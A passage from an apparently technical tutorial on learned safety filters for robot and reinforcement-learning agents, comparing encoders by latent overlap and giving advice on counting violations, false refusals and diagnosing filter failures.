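Cells B and D contain 40 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse both cells to catch every unsafe transition, but it can accept all the other cells. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse without missing an unsafe one. Allowing a few misses can greatly reduce that share. If the filter accepted cell B, it would miss 2 of the 10 unsafe transitions but refuse only 10% of the safe ones.

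The overlap depends on the size of the cells. Putting every transition in one cell would give 100% overlap, and giving each transition its own cell would give 0%, so the overlap is useful only for comparing representations at the same resolution. A trained classifier can also separate transitions within a cell, unless the encoder gives them exactly the same latent state.

### Three encoders compared

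The study used the overlap to compare three ways of building a filter. In a simulated maze, a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A randomly placed block appears only in the camera images, while sensors also measure the ball's position and speed. If the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

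- **Planner's encoder:** the world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier then learns to predict safety from its latent state.
- **Joint encoder:** the world model learns to predict the safety labels along with everything else.
- **Separate encoder:** a second encoder learns from the safety labels alone, and the planner keeps the original world model.

All three filters had a conformal threshold with a 2% target, based on 598 unsafe actions. The study also tested them on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

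| Measure | Planner's encoder | Joint encoder | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, block only | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Goals reached with the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in a contact | 4% | 1% | 7% |

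The planner's encoder had discarded information about the block. Its filter accepted 15% of the unsafe actions caused by the block but still met the 2% target, because these are only a small share of all unsafe actions. An average guarantee can therefore hold even when a filter misses one type of hazard much more often than others.

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the goals, and 48% of episodes ended in a contact. The separate encoder's filter preserved that success rate and prevented most of the contacts. The other two filters allowed fewer contacts, but in more than 60% of episodes they stopped the planner from finishing.

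A classifier that received the exact state, including the position of the block, refused 26% of safe actions, while the same type of classifier with the separate encoder refused 16%. The exact state contains more information, but the separate encoder had probably already learned which details matter for safety.

The study covers one maze, one world model, and a single training run for each of the first two encoders. The separate encoder's advantage disappeared at a target of 20%. The 2% guarantee applies to random actions like those in the recordings, not to the planner's actions.

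In a simulated task with a cart on a track, training an encoder with safety labels worked much better than training it without them. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) estimated how much safety can differ between states that an encoder maps to the same latent state. This difference was small enough for a usable safety bound in 29 of 30 encoders trained with a safety loss, and in none of the 29 trained without one. The world model's prediction error did not distinguish these encoders from the others, so a designer can't rely on accurate predictions as evidence that an encoder represents safety well.

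No encoder can recover a hazard that the sensors don't detect. In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. The filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials when it had only an ordinary camera, but lifted it every time when an infrared camera was added.

A simple classifier's accuracy on ordinary camera images was only 63% when safe and unsafe images counted equally. Its raw accuracy of 87% would have made the camera look adequate. Kim and colleagues propose measuring how much an image reduces uncertainty about the safety label. They estimated a reduction of 22% for the ordinary camera and 80% for infrared. They also trained a world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. In 20 trials without an infrared camera, the filter based on this model lifted the pan every time,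 though often earlier than necessary.

### Judging a result

Violations during training matter most when the agent learns on a real machine. A fair count of violations includes those in the pre-training data and those that happened while the designer tuned the settings. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend tuning ε and γ during pre-training, because tuning them on the real task would be unsafe.

Violations after training show how safe the finished agent is. Testing the agent in a simulator with the filter switched off is also useful, because Anisimov and colleagues warn that a filter can hide a policy's loss of safe behaviour.

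A test without violations is weak evidence of safety unless it includes many runs. Cloete and colleagues use the rule that if N independent runs are all safe, the failure probability is at most p with confidence 1 − (1 − p)^N. At 95% confidence, 100 safe runs rule out only failure rates above about 3%, and it takes about 3,000 to rule out rates above 0.1%.

A filter can make two kinds of error. A *missed failure* is an unsafe action that it accepts, and a *false refusal* is a safe action that it rejects. It is easy to lower either rate by letting the other rise, so a result should include both rates. To identify false refusals, the designer has to know what would have happened if the agent had executed the rejected action. In a simulator, the designer can execute the action and then let the recovery policy take over. If that policy is poor, some false refusals will look justified. Kim and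 colleagues avoided the problem on a real robot by using an empty bottle, so every refusal was false.

Recovery RL's main measure, (successes + 1) / (violations + 1), combines safety and performance in a single number. Very different agents can therefore get the same score:

| Agent | Successes | Violations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fails half the time | 500 | 500 | 1 |
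| Works slowly | 99 | 1 | 50 |
| Works quickly | 999 | 19 | 50 |

If each violation destroys a robot, the last two agents are far from equivalent. Averaging the ratio over several runs adds another problem. Suppose an agent has 100 successes in each of two runs, with no violations in the first and 20 in the second. The ratios are 101 and 4.8, which average 53, but pooling the counts first gives 9.6. The separate counts are more informative, although Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method to maximise the ratio. Their reward curves leave out episodes with violations, so they show only how well an agent performs when it stays safe.

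### Finding the cause of a problem

The counts show that something is wrong but not what to change. The table lists common symptoms and ways to test for their causes.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails although the critic's scores were low | The critic underestimates the risk of actions missing from its data, or discounting hides distant failures | Check whether the data contain similar actions, and compare the threshold with γ^H |
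| The critic gives a warning, but the agent still fails | The recovery policy is poor, or the warning came too late | In a simulator, restart from the first warning and search for any sequence of actions that avoids the failure |
| The filter refuses nearly everything | The representation mixes safe and unsafe situations, or the critic is too pessimistic | Measure the overlap, then execute refused actions in a simulator |
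| The agent explores less and less | Failed attempts are shrinking the learned safe set | Track the size of the safe set during training |
| The overall miss rate is low, but one type of hazard gets through | The encoder discards that hazard, or the sensors don't show it | Compare scores for pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard |
| The miss rate rises above the calibrated limit | The agent's behaviour has changed since calibration | Recalibrate on unsafe actions from the latest policy |
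| The filter intervenes in time, but its action doesn't help | The world model doesn't capture what the action does | Compare predicted and recorded outcomes of recovery actions |
| The agent is safe only with the filter on | The task policy never learned safe behaviour, or lost it | Test the policy without the filter in a simulator |
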